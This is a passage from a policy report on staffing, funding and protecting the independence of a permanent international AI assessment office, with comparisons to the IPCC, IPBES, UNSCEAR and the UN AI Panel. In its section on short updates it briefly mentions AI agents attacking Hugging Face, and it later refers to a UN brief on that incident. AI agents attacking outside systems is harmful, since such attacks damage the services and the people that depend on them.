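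Group discussion can distort the result. The Council's full report, *Climate change assessments*, cites studies in which informal methods, especially those aimed at consensus, gave too little weight to extreme outcomes. Ressa remarked that consensus had pulled the UN Panel's text towards the centre, which suggests the same effect. To limit this effect, staff can ask each expert privately for an estimate before the group meets, and the authors can publish the spread of estimates.

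Careless wording invites criticism. The UN brief explained that words such as "goal" and "try" were shorthand and did not imply humanlike minds. Tucker and colleagues then found a passage in which agents, for the sake of the group, "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward. An editor with a list of agreed terms would probably have questioned it.

### Reviewing, with a record of every comment

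The British rules make the secretariat responsible for collating the Expert Advisory Panel's comments but do not require a written reply to each one. The IPCC does require written replies, and found this difficult. Drafts of its 2007 assessment drew 90,000 comments, a few thousand for an average chapter. The InterAcademy Council warned that authors on a tight schedule might not consider every comment carefully and could miss errors that reviewers had spotted.

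As a remedy, the Council proposed sorting the comments by importance. Each IPCC chapter has at least two review editors, scientists who check that the authors deal with criticism properly. These editors would summarise the most significant issues soon after the comments arrive. Authors would answer those issues in detail and reply briefly to other substantive comments, but would not have to reply to corrections of spelling or style.

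A numbered log of review comments would suit a yearly AI report well. For each comment, the secretariat would record the reviewer's name, the passage, the authors' reply and any change to the text. If two rounds of review produced 3,000 comments and each took ten minutes to log, route and check, the work would take 500 hours. Most of it would fall in a few weeks, so one person could not manage it alone.

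Sorting comments gives staff some power, since they could class an awkward objection as a matter of style. Reviewers should therefore see how staff have classed their comments and be able to appeal to a review editor. The authors still decide what the chapter says.

If the replies in the review log say only "noted", that is an early sign of trouble. A later and worse sign is public criticism that a reviewer had already raised privately without getting an answer. The secretariat should publish the log with the report so that outsiders can check for both.

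### Sign-off and translation

Under the British procedures, the Chair and the secretariat try to bring the advisory panel to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides. Members who still disagree with the near-final version can record their dissent in a footnote or an appendix.

Involving the secretariat in seeking consensus is a weakness, because staff with a deadline have a reason to prefer whichever wording ends the argument. It would be safer for them to arrange the meetings and keep the minutes while the Chair negotiates. After sign-off, the staff should lock the text and let nobody alter a finding without the Chair's written consent. A failure at this stage usually becomes public when a contributor disowns the report or dissents in the press.

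Translation can accidentally change a finding, for instance by turning "may" into "will". The UN Panel's website is in six languages, and a permanent body would probably need its summary in as many. The secretariat can hire the translators, but scientists who speak each language should approve a glossary of key terms and check every statement of probability. A second translator can test the result by translating a few of those statements back into English.

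### Release and correction

On release day the secretariat publishes the report, the log and the press material, and arranges interviews. The scientists decide who may speak for the body. After critics accused IPCC leaders of advocating particular climate policies, the InterAcademy Council recommended written guidelines on who could speak for the IPCC and how.

In the press release for the UN brief, one quotation contains the same sentence twice, and the brief's web page gives its title in two different forms. These errors do not affect the science, but they suggest that the office was rushed and had nobody free to proofread.

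The IPCC's 2007 assessment contained a false statement about Himalayan glaciers, which led to closer scrutiny of its science, according to PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010). The InterAcademy Council called the IPCC's response to reports of errors slow and inadequate. This was partly because the full membership met only once a year. An informal executive team met monthly in between, but it had no real authority, and others sometimes ignored or overturned its decisions.

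An AI assessment body can avoid this with a short written procedure. The staff acknowledge a reported error within, say, three working days. The authors decide within two weeks whether the error is real and whether it changes a finding. The Chair approves the correction, and the secretariat issues a new version with a dated note. The UN Panel has adopted part of this procedure by promising to post updated versions of its brief at the same address and to list the earlier ones. The procedure has failed if the text changes without a note or a complaint goes unanswered for months.

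### Short updates between yearly reports

The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* appeared in October 2025, nine months after the full report. In that time, new training techniques enabled AI systems to reason step by step and work on their own for longer. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl promised policymakers timely evidence of the same high standard as the full report.

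The UN Panel's brief of 21 September 2026 responded to a single incident, so its speed is easier to measure. The agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the brief came out 52 to 82 days later, depending on the date of the attack. OpenAI and two independent research organisations published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026), 26 days before the brief.

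Between half and two-thirds of the delay therefore came before the main evidence was public. The Panel could have saved at most 26 days by writing faster. Earlier access to evidence, perhaps through a standing arrangement with an intermediary, might have saved more. Even with the delay, the brief reached governments about eight months before the next yearly report, due in May 2027.

Publishing that quickly meant the Panel released the text unedited. A permanent office could allow 30 days after good evidence is published and use five of them for comments from six to eight outside experts. Five days is too short for a full review, but long enough to catch an unexplained choice of case or a misleading phrase.

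Only the scientists should decide when an update is worth writing. A sensible test is whether an event changes a finding in the last report and whether there is enough evidence to assess it. Each update should list the findings it changes, so that readers do not have to compare the two documents themselves. A small office can probably write only two or three updates a year, because the same people are also preparing the next full report.

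### How the IPCC divides the work

In 2010 the IPCC had a central secretariat of ten people in Geneva, up from four in earlier years. They organised meetings, managed the budget and website, and helped scientists from developing countries to travel. Most of the support for authors came from the technical support units of the three working groups. Each unit had the equivalent of five to ten full-time staff, who organised authors' meetings, compiled and edited drafts, and coordinated the reviews. Together the three units were up to three times the size of the central secretariat.

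This arrangement puts staff close to the scientists they help, but it gives influence to whoever pays. Two co-chairs lead each working group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and one co-chair's country funds the unit. Up to 2010, only developed countries had been willing to do so. According to *Climate change assessments*, the co-chair whose country housed the unit generally had "a particularly strong voice". The review suggested that foundations or companies could help developing countries set up units, if they attached no conditions.

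Some people who answered the review's questionnaire called the central office political and ineffective, while others thought it did a fine job with too few staff. Many warned against simply making it bigger. The reviewers concluded that it could no longer do all its work satisfactorily, partly because its position inside a UN agency restricted its staffing and budget.

They recommended having an executive director, who would be a senior scientist with the same standing as the working groups' co-chairs and would serve for one assessment. They also recommended an executive committee of no more than 12 people, including three independent members, to act between the yearly meetings.

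An AI office should copy the IPCC's senior appointment but not its separate units. An IPCC unit lasts several years, long enough to justify recruiting and training its staff, but a yearly report would suffer whenever a unit closed or moved. The five secretariat staff at Mila already resemble a small technical support unit near the Chair. In a permanent office, scientific officers could do that work centrally, each assigned to a few chapters. The head of the office would need enough scientific standing to argue with the chair. The head would also need a term of about five years, because a term tied to one assessment would last only twelve months.

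### A plan for 15 posts

The following illustrative plan assumes one full report a year, two or three short updates, and a chair and writers whom the secretariat does not employ. The secretariat would have 15 posts, one more than the number of people in the International AI Safety Report's secretariat in February 2026, when that team also had outside help with citations and copyediting. The cost would depend largely on the host's pay scale.

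| Post | Number | Main work | Busiest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | Runs the office, keeps the timetable, deals with the chair and the host | All year |
| Scientific officers | 5 | Four support groups of chapters; one coordinates updates | Drafting and review |
| Evidence and citations | 2 | Search the literature, archive sources, check every reference | Months 3 to 6 |
| Reviews | 2 | Recruit reviewers, keep the comment log, support the review editors | Months 7 to 9 |
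| Company data | 1 | Prepares requests and deals with the intermediary | Months 2 to 6 |
| Legal and conflicts of interest | 1 | Checks declarations, contracts and confidentiality terms | Months 1 to 3 |
| Publication and translation | 1 | Manages editing, translators, release and corrections | Months 10 to 12 |
| Administration | 2 | Handle meetings, travel, payments and records | All year |

If money runs short, one of the two administrative posts should be cut first, because a host organisation can often handle payroll and travel booking. Reimbursements would then take longer, which would hurt scientists who cannot pay for a flight in advance. Many of them are likely to come from poorer countries, so the head of the secretariat should watch whether attendance from those countries falls.

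The next post to cut should be the scientific officer for updates. The office could still publish a yearly report, but a brief like the UN Panel's would take other officers away from their chapters, and the scientists would have to delay either the brief or the report. Losing a second scientific officer would leave three to support all the chapters, and the authors would have to do more of their own coordination.

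The company data post comes fourth. Without it, the authors would depend on what companies chose to publish, as they did for the first editions of the International AI Safety Report. Their work could still be sound, but it would lag further behind the newest systems.

These four cuts would leave 11 people. The office should keep the evidence, review and legal posts through all four, because without them readers could not check where a finding came from, how its authors answered criticism or what interests they had. If the budget fell further, the office should shorten the report before giving up the comment log or reference checks.

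## Funding the secretariat for the long term

A secretariat with 15 posts would cost about $6.8 million a year, including meetings, translation and a fee to its host. Governments could easily afford that, but it is more than the IPCC received from all its donors in 2025. The secretariat would also have to collect the money every year, and it should be able to survive the loss of any single funder.

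### Money from governments

Assessed contributions, which member states owe under an agreed scale, are the most dependable source of funding for a permanent office because ministries don't have to decide each year whether its last report justified the money. They fail when a large member does not pay. Nearly 200 countries agreed on a core budget of €81.5 million for the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) in 2026 and 2027, as Abnett reported in *Countries agree 10% increase for UN climate budget*. According to Outlook Business' *UN Climate Body Budget Gets 10% Hike at Bonn Climate Talks*, the American share was 22 per cent and the Chinese share 20 per cent, up from 15. But President Trump had halted international climate funding, and Bloomberg Philanthropies pledged to fill the gap, which left more than a fifth of the core budget dependent on one private foundation.

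The IPCC relies on voluntary contributions, which donors can stop at any time. According to an IPCC budget paper (2025) that lists every cash contribution since 1989, the United States gave 1.96 million Swiss francs (CHF) in 2016, 45 per cent of the total, and nothing in 2017. Other donors gave so much more that recorded income rose slightly, although part of the increase consisted of pledges for later years. The IPCC could not have counted on other donors to make up the loss. A donor of this size has influence over the work even if it never makes a demand, because the staff know that one unwelcome chapter could lead it to withdraw its funding.

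Multi-year pledges reduce donors' leverage over a secretariat only until they run out. In 2018 France pledged CHF 4.66 million, paid in four equal instalments from 2019 to 2022. Its contribution for 2023 was CHF 571,000, about half of one instalment. Denmark pledged CHF 1.54 million, also in 2018, made its last payment in 2022 and had given nothing more by June 2025. A permanent office should therefore stagger donors' pledges so that only a few expire in any one year, and ask donors to announce renewals a year ahead.

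Some donors tie their money to one project. Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States gave the IPCC CHF 904,508 for a technical support unit in Malaysia. This was a good use of tied money because it helped a developing country host a unit. But tied money can also go unspent. Norway gave CHF 106,534 in 2021 for a single methodology report, and four years later the IPCC still held CHF 17,315 of it while the rest of its fund was shrinking. Tied money also gives donors influence over the choice of subjects. If one government paid only for work on cyberattacks, the chapter on cyberattacks would have more staff than the others, however important the scientists thought it was.

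### Lent staff, free offices and private money

Governments and international organisations can also lend staff. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the IPCC's host, pays the IPCC's Secretary, the UN Environment Programme pays the Deputy Secretary, and China has lent a junior officer. Lent staff cost the office little, but their careers depend on the lender, which can recall them while a report is being drafted. The International AI Safety Report is especially exposed to this risk because most of its secretariat works for a British government institute. A permanent office can safely borrow people for short tasks, but it should employ its own head, legal officer and review staff.

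A host can also start charging for services it used to provide free. For 2026, the IPCC's host, WMO, moved CHF 300,000 of administrative support from its own budget to the IPCC's fund. This doubled WMO's charges for administration, computing and utilities to CHF 600,000.

Host countries often provide buildings or meeting rooms. In the first half of 2025, China, Japan and Spain each provided facilities for an IPCC meeting. If one of them had withdrawn, the IPCC could have met elsewhere. A free headquarters creates more dependence, because the country that owns the building can later ask for rent or ask for the building back, and moving would interrupt work on a yearly report.

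Foundations can decide faster than governments and can pay for work that no ministry wants to fund, but they can also come to dominate a budget. The UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) shows that the fund had received $37.0 million by the end of August 2026. Bloomberg Philanthropies gave $12.05 million of this and the Wellcome Trust $6.17 million, and together with two smaller foundations they supplied half of the money. Foundation trustees can also change their priorities, and some foundations that fund work on AI owe their wealth to AI companies.

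The UN resolution invites companies to contribute to the UN Panel. Mishra and Manger (2025) warned in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* that private sponsors could turn financial power into political influence. An office that assesses the products of a few companies should take no money from them, since even an unconditional gift would give readers a reason to doubt a reassuring finding. Governments that want the industry to share the cost can tax it and fund the office themselves.

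An endowment would free the office from yearly fundraising, but if the trustees spent 4 per cent of it a year, a budget of $6.78 million would need about $170 million. A smaller endowment could pay for the five evidence, review and legal posts that the office should cut last. At $220,000 a post plus a 13 per cent host fee, those cost $1.24 million a year and would need about $31 million at the same spending rate. An endowment can still lose value in a market fall, and whoever appoints the trustees has power over the office.

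### How the UN pays for its Panel

An early draft of the UN resolution named the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO as the bodies that would support the Panel. Negotiators then removed the names and asked the Secretary-General to arrange support within existing resources, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. All three bodies supply the secretariat today, but the resolution does not oblige any of them to.

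The UN General Assembly therefore voted no new money for the Panel. In 2024, by contrast, the committee that voted on a 21-member scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war first received a statement of the panel's budget implications, *Programme budget implications of draft resolution A/C.1/79/L.39*. Such a statement doesn't guarantee money, but it makes governments look at the cost before they vote.

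Resources were already thin. Mishra and Manger report that in December 2024 the UN's advisory committee on budgets recommended phased financing for the Global Digital Compact and asked for some functions of the new digital technology office to be clarified. That office had secured "only a handful of posts" and relied heavily on voluntary funding. Meanwhile, the UN was cutting staff and planning to move some work to cheaper cities.

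In February 2026 a journalist asked Secretary-General António Guterres how the UN, which expected to run out of money in July, could support the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Guterres replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). He also expected member states to pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules. He did not give a budget or name a donor, and neither does the Panel's FAQ, so it remains unclear what the Panel costs in 2026 and who has given money to it.

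The resolution calls for voluntary contributions to be public. The Panel could follow the ITU, which lists each contribution with its donor, amount and purpose. The ITU's list includes items as small as a junior professional officer and 5,000 towards a celebratory dinner. If the Panel published a similar list that also covered lent staff, readers could see how much the Panel depends on any one government or company.

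### The American withdrawal and the IPCC's shrinking fund

In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international organisations, including IPBES, according to the Media India Group. The IPCC responded that it was a voluntary body open to all (EnviroNews Nigeria, *U.S. withdrawal*, 2026). The United States was a founding member of IPBES. In a statement, IPBES described American scientists and policymakers as some of its most engaged contributors (Maine Environmental News, *United States’ Announced Intention to Withdraw from Participation in IPBES*, 2026).

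It is unclear how much money IPBES will lose. Its members adopted revised budgets for 2026 and 2027 in February and noted a growing need for funding, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The IPCC received CHF 5.29 million from 29 donors in 2024, according to its accounts. The United States was the largest donor, giving CHF 1.45 million, or 27 per cent.

The American money seems to have stopped well before the announcement. The United States had given nothing in 2025 by the end of June, and the IPCC's total for the year fell by about CHF 1.5 million, almost exactly the American contribution in 2024. The true loss may be larger. In early 2025 the IPCC still listed the United States as a host of a technical support unit and part of its data centre, and the accounts don't include a value for either.

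The American withdrawal explains only part of the decline. The European Union's recorded contributions fell from CHF 3.15 million in 2023, when it was the largest donor, to CHF 40,000 in 2024. This drop was larger than the American one, even though the EU had not left. The IPCC records some pledges in full in the year donors announce them, so the change in cash may have been smaller. Total recorded income fell from CHF 8.8 million to CHF 3.8 million in two years.

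The IPCC spent CHF 6.9 million in 2025, according to its fundraising paper (IPCC, 2026). Spending exceeded income, and preliminary figures show that the fund fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million by 1 January 2026. The IPCC secretariat left a junior post vacant, cut staff travel and wrote to governments to ask for more money. After a meeting in March, IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures, IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline* reported a warning that the fund would probably run out soon without larger contributions or spending cuts.

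Late payments make the shortage worse. In June 2026 an IPCC official told delegates in Bonn that the panel had received 19 per cent of its approved budget for the year, according to PINA. That was more than the 11 per cent it had received in the first half of 2025, and most donors pay in the second half of the year. An office with little cash might miss a payroll before that money arrives.

The IPCC could survive on its present income, but only by greatly changing how it works. Under the "severe" cuts modelled in its paper, it would hold all meetings online and stop editing, translating and printing its reports, reducing spending to about CHF 3 million a year from 2027. Most of the fund's money helps people from developing countries and former communist economies attend meetings, so they would probably lose most. Before an online session in December 2026, more than 30 African countries warned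 of unreliable electricity and internet connections. Fewer than ten managed to take part, according to a negotiator from Chad quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

### A full account and no permission to spend it

In April 2026 the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, told Inside Climate News that the troubles of the panel's fund gave him no "existential angst" (*Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*). By December he was calling the situation "existential". The fund still had money, but the secretariat cannot spend anything until member governments agree on a budget, and they had not agreed on one for 2027.

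The argument was about the timetable for three major reports. Many richer countries, small island states and the least developed countries wanted them by 2028, in time for a review under the Paris climate agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya wanted longer, partly to protect scientific rigour and let more countries take part (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Some countries objected to budget proposals because the proposals seemed to favour one timetable. In October delegates in Addis Ababa reduced seven possible timetables to four and then ran out of time (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

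On 4 December, after meeting online for three days, governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027 and again postponed the decision on timing. Robert Vautard, co-chair of one of the working groups, said work could continue "but under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

A country can therefore have leverage over an assessment without paying for it. Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya had together given the IPCC about CHF 630,000 by June 2025, less than 0.4 per cent of all contributions since 1989, and India does not appear on the list of donors. Many of the countries on the other side had also paid little. When a budget needs everyone's consent, any member can block it to win an argument about something else, and caps on donors' contributions do not prevent this.

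A permanent AI office should have a fallback budget, with last year's budget continuing automatically whenever governments fail to agree on a new one. In December 2024 the IPCC (2024) told governments that it would use a provisional budget for 2025 until they next met. The secretariat could keep working because governments had approved that budget at an earlier session.

### An illustrative budget

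The figures below are assumptions for the 15-post office.

| Item | Yearly cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $3.30 million | 15 posts at an average of $220,000, including pensions and insurance |
| Meetings | $1.50 million | Three four-day meetings for 50 travellers, with $300,000 left for other events |
| Writing and translation | $1.20 million | Editing, design, translators and outside checks |
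| Subtotal | $6.00 million | |
| Host fee | $0.78 million | 13 per cent for payroll, legal and financial services |
| **Total** | **$6.78 million** | |

The meetings line looks about right on a rough check against the IPCC's budget, which allows CHF 4,000 for each journey and CHF 30,000 a day for a meeting of its elected bureau. At those rates, and assuming a franc is worth about $1.25, a four-day meeting for 50 travellers costs about $400,000, so three cost $1.2 million.

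The staff line is probably too low for Geneva. The IPCC's 2026 budget has CHF 2.54 million (about $3.2 million) for established posts, excluding the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. One junior professional post appears to cost CHF 146,400 (about $183,000). An average of $220,000 per post leaves little room above that for five scientific officers and a senior scientist as head. If the average rose to $260,000, the total budget would grow by a tenth, to $7.46 million. Before approaching donors, the founders should replace the average with the chosen host's cost for each grade and city.

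Translation could also cost more than the table allows. The IPCC added CHF 612,000 (about $765,000) to its 2026 budget for technical editing in five languages, and that sum excludes payments to translators. An AI office could stay within $1.2 million by translating only the summary and the updates.

The host fee is the easiest item to negotiate. WMO charges the IPCC CHF 600,000, about 5 per cent of the IPCC's proposed budget for 2026, although WMO also provides free offices and pays the Secretary. A fee of 5 per cent instead of 13 would save the AI office $480,000 a year, enough for two posts.

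### How long a reserve lasts after a donor leaves

Suppose that an office holds a reserve worth a share *r* of its yearly budget and loses a donor who paid a share *d*. Each year it must now find *d* from the reserve, which lasts *r*/*d* years. In months:

**months covered = 12 × reserve share ÷ donor share**

If a donor that provides 40 per cent of the budget withdraws, a reserve of half a year's budget can cover the shortfall for 12 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 15 months without any cuts.

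| Share of the budget that leaves | Reserve of 3 months' spending | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 months | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| 20% | 15 months | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| 30% | 10 months | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 40% | 7.5 months | 15 | 22.5 | 30 |

The formula overstates how long a reserve will last if the office was already running a deficit before the donor left, as the IPCC was. At the start of 2026 the IPCC's reserve was ten times the last American contribution, so the formula would give it ten years. The IPCC itself projects that the money will run out by the end of 2028 if income stays at CHF 3.8 million a year and spending follows the plan. The gap would be CHF 5.0 million in 2026, 6.0 million in 2027 and 3.8 million in 2028, which together slightly exceed the CHF 14.7 million in the fund. An office that already runs a deficit should divide its reserve by the whole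 yearly gap rather than by the lost contribution alone.

The number of months needed depends on how quickly another donor can pay. A government that agrees to help may have to wait up to a year for its next budget and then needs time to transfer the money, so 15 months is a reasonable minimum. With a six-month reserve, the formula would allow one donor to supply up to 40 per cent of the secretariat's funding.

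That limit is too generous because donors can leave close together. The IPCC's largest donor of 2023 almost stopped giving in 2024, and its largest donor of 2024 had given nothing by the middle of 2025. An office with a six-month reserve can survive 15 months without its two largest donors only if they supply no more than 40 per cent of its budget between them, which means a cap of 20 per cent each.

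The cap has to include what a country pays through the host. If a country owes 22 per cent of the host's assessed budget, and that budget covers half of the office's costs, the country already pays 11 per cent of those costs. Under a 20 per cent cap, it could then give at most another 9 per cent directly.

The six-month reserve would be $3.39 million. The office also needs money to close down properly. The IPCC puts its own closing costs at CHF 5 million. For a smaller office, three months' spending, or $1.70 million, would pay for a reduced staff to finish the current report and archive the records. If the office saved a tenth of its budget each year, it would need seven and a half years to build both funds, so the founders should contribute a large part of the money at the start.

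The following rules would put these limits into practice:

No payer may cover more than 20 per cent of the secretariat's yearly spending, or 30 per cent in the first three years, counting its share of the host's assessed budget. Anything a donor gives above its limit goes into a general reserve, as do unexpected gifts. The secretariat keeps six months' spending in that reserve and three months' spending in a separate closing fund. Planned spending may not exceed assessed contributions and signed pledges for that year, and no more than a quarter of pledged income may expire in the same year. Tied money may make up at most 15 per cent of income and may pay only for subjects that the scientists have already chosen. If governments do not agree on a budget in time, the previous year's budget continues for twelve months. The secretariat publishes every contribution within 30 days, including lent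 staff and free premises, with its value and purpose.

The second rule allows the office to accept a large contribution from one government. If a government offered $2.71 million a year, or 40 per cent of the budget, half could pay for the current year's work and half would fill the six-month reserve in two and a half years. The office would still have to find the remaining 80 per cent of its budget elsewhere. During the first three years the donor could cover up to 30 per cent of spending, but losing the donor then would be more dangerous because the reserve would still be small.

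## Protecting the findings from governments, companies and the host

Donors can influence an assessment, but so can governments, companies and the host organisation, through five decisions: who chooses the scientists, who appoints and can dismiss the head of the secretariat, who settles the final wording, who sees the drafts, and who releases the report. A founding text that declares the secretariat independent can still leave all five decisions to people with a stake in the findings.

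### Choosing the scientists

Governments elect the chair of the IPCC, and in 2002 they voted out Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had spoken bluntly about global warming and wanted a second term. The year before, a lobbyist for ExxonMobil had asked the White House whether the United States could have him replaced. The American government backed his rival, Rajendra Pachauri of India, who won by 76 votes to 49. Pachauri also had wide support among developing countries, so the lobbying may not have decided the vote.

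A single government chose the chair of the International AI Safety Report. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, found that Bengio's last documented term ran until 31 March 2026 and could not identify a renewal, though there may well have been one. If terms and renewals aren't public, a government can remove a chair by quietly letting a term lapse.

The UN's procedure is safer because the General Assembly voted on the Secretary-General's list for the UN Panel as a whole, so no state could strike out a single name. However, the Assembly barred only UN employees, not people with close ties to governments. The Panel's one Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Another member, Yutaka Matsuo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under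 Japan's Cabinet Office. Both serve in a personal capacity but keep their other posts. A permanent body could ask an independent committee to check candidates' ties to governments as well as to companies before anyone votes.

### Appointing and dismissing the head of the secretariat

The head of the secretariat controls the timetable, the staff and how comments are handled, and usually owes the job to the host. The governments that negotiated the UN Panel's terms were wary of giving a host this influence. UN agencies compete for AI mandates and shrinking donor money, and Oweke reports that governments wanted to limit the UN to administrative and logistical help. They were also unwilling to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone.

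That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, under Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology. In their July critique of the Panel's independence, Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the office has its own policy mandate and called for a firewall between the office and the scientific work. The resolution gives the Panel no say in who runs its secretariat. Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor could appoint a different envoy.

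International officials can lose their posts for political reasons. In April 2002 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, about three years before his term was due to end. The United States had led the campaign to remove him and accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said he was removed because he had tried to bring Iraq under the organisation's inspections. In 2003, after he had been replaced, a tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation.

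The head therefore needs protection that applies before a dismissal takes effect. The host could appoint the head from a shortlist the scientists had agreed, for a single five-year term, so that the head would not have to please anyone to win a second. Dismissal would require misconduct or incapacity, written reasons, and the agreement of both the host and two-thirds of the scientists. An appeal panel from outside the host would hear any challenge before the dismissal took effect. The chair should not be able to dismiss the head alone, because the head may have to enforce the disclosure rules against the chair.

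### Five ways to settle the final text

| Body | Who has the last word | Time taken | What governments gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, which approve the summary line by line with the authors present | 2015 to 2023 for the sixth assessment | Joint ownership and, in practice, a veto each |
| IPBES | Governments, in the same way | About three years per assessment | The same, in a shorter cycle |
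| UNSCEAR | Scientists sent by member states | Three years for its Fukushima study | Expert comment on the drafts |
| International AI Safety Report | The Chair | About seven months for writing, review and production | Comments on the drafts and a right to record dissent |
| UN Panel | The 40 members | Under five months for the first report | Up to two briefings a year, but no role in the text |

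At the IPCC, governments must reach consensus on every sentence of the summary for policymakers. They accept the underlying chapters without editing them, and the authors can refuse any change to the summary that contradicts those chapters. The best-known case of dilution happened in Berlin in April 2014. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained to the co-chairs that governments had approved his part of the summary only after deleting almost three-quarters of it. The chapter itself was left intact, but few ministers read beyond the summary.

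IPBES governments also approve summaries line by line, as they did over six days in Paris in 2019 for the global assessment of biodiversity. IPBES has a reputation for a lighter procedure mainly because its assessments take less time. The problem documented there is closer to neglect. The 2019 review advised IPBES to feed more of its work into policy, which suggests that approval had not been enough to make governments use the findings.

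Governments can delay a report without changing its wording by leaving the secretariat too small to publish it promptly. UNSCEAR's member states send delegations of scientists to a yearly session in Vienna, where they comment on drafts and agree on the text. The General Assembly then receives the report without negotiating its wording. The committee published its study of the March 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in April 2014. Its review of the health effects of Chernobyl, part of its 2008 report, took longer to publish and appeared only in 2011. At the time the secretariat had a single professional post, and the committee had warned that this was hampering its work.

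Ireland recorded its dissent in the interim International AI Safety Report, and the Chair did not have to weaken a finding to satisfy Ireland. The risk of this arrangement is that governments may ignore a text they do not control. The American seat on the 2026 advisory panel was empty, but that does not establish why the United States stayed away.

The UN Panel's members have even more freedom, but they may have diluted their own text. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that the Preliminary Report's definition of AI describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and leaves out the people who design and train them. He blamed an apparent wish to seem neutral. He also found a sentence elsewhere in the report that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

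His example is weaker evidence against independent panels than it looks, because a text can become less pointed whether diplomats or scientists negotiate it. The OECD's 2019 definition of AI referred to "human-defined objectives", and governments dropped those words in 2023, well before the Panel existed.

### Whether governments should approve the findings

Supporters of approval argue that it makes governments share responsibility for the science. A minister whose delegation agreed to a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as foreign or biased. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested that the UN produce periodic reports with member states deeply involved, as the IPCC does, because this can give scientific conclusions political legitimacy. Oweke warns that complete isolation from governments can make findings irrelevant to policymakers.

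Critics reply that governments use approval to remove whatever embarrasses them. Katharine Mach and colleagues tested this by comparing successive drafts of IPCC summaries in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016). The text usually grew during government review and approval, by 17 to 53 per cent across recent reports, but it shrank where a subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree. Approval therefore puts little of an IPCC summary at risk, mainly the passages that a government most wants removed.

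Governments do not always stand behind findings they have approved. In October 2018 they approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of global warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it.

Critics have a weaker case when they blame approval for the IPCC's slowness. The sixth assessment had more than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers, according to Geden (2025), and their work took up most of the eight years. The last approval session, in Interlaken in March 2023, took seven days instead of the planned five, a delay that would be tolerable for a yearly AI report.

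If governments had to approve findings by consensus, a finding might not survive one government's refusal. In the IPCC's dispute over its timetable, a few governments used the need for consensus to hold up decisions for months. Governments would have similar opportunities with an AI assessment, because the leading companies are concentrated in two countries. Under IPCC rules, the United States could have blocked the brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, which concerned an American company. The Panel stated in its press release that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and a delegate instructed to protect the industry would have had an obvious reason to seek the deletion of that sentence.

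Governments should be able to comment on a yearly AI report, but its publication should not need their approval. To give them a reason to take the report seriously, the scientists should ask them at the start which questions it should address, answer their comments in writing and print any formal dissent. Some governments will probably still use the report less than if they had a veto, but that is a smaller loss than letting one government stop the report.

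### Seeing drafts and releasing the report

Even without a vote, a company that sees a draft early can prepare its rebuttal or lobby a government before anyone else has read the text. On the UN Panel, members employed by technology companies can read every working group's drafts. A permanent body should forbid members to share drafts with their employers. Governments and companies that review a draft should all receive it on the same day, and their comments should go into the same public log.

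The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that each working group publish its report as a preliminary draft as soon as the group has approved it. If a later reader persuaded the authors to drop a passage, anyone could find the change by comparing the two versions. Early publication would suit short updates less well, since the press would report on a draft about a current incident before reviewers had checked it.

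The right to release the report needs a firmer basis than either existing body has. According to the FAQ of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". But the founding resolution contains no such sentence, and UN staff could change the FAQ without asking the General Assembly.

The United Nations also owns the copyright in the Preliminary Report, as the British Crown does in the International AI Safety Report. The UN report's disclaimer, however, makes the Panel responsible for its content and publication. Neither host appears to have used its copyright to stop publication. Still, the scientists should have a permanent right to publish their own text, which the hosting agreement can set out. They also need a copy of the final file and somewhere else to post it, because a legal right is of little use on release day if the host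 controls the only website.

### Company ties on the UN Panel

The UN General Assembly's resolution on the Panel requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated and, if appointed, throughout their term. It orders that voluntary contributions be published, but not members' declarations, and it has no rule on when a member must stand aside. The limit of two members per affiliation restricts each company but not the industry as a whole, so 20 companies could in theory fill all 40 seats.

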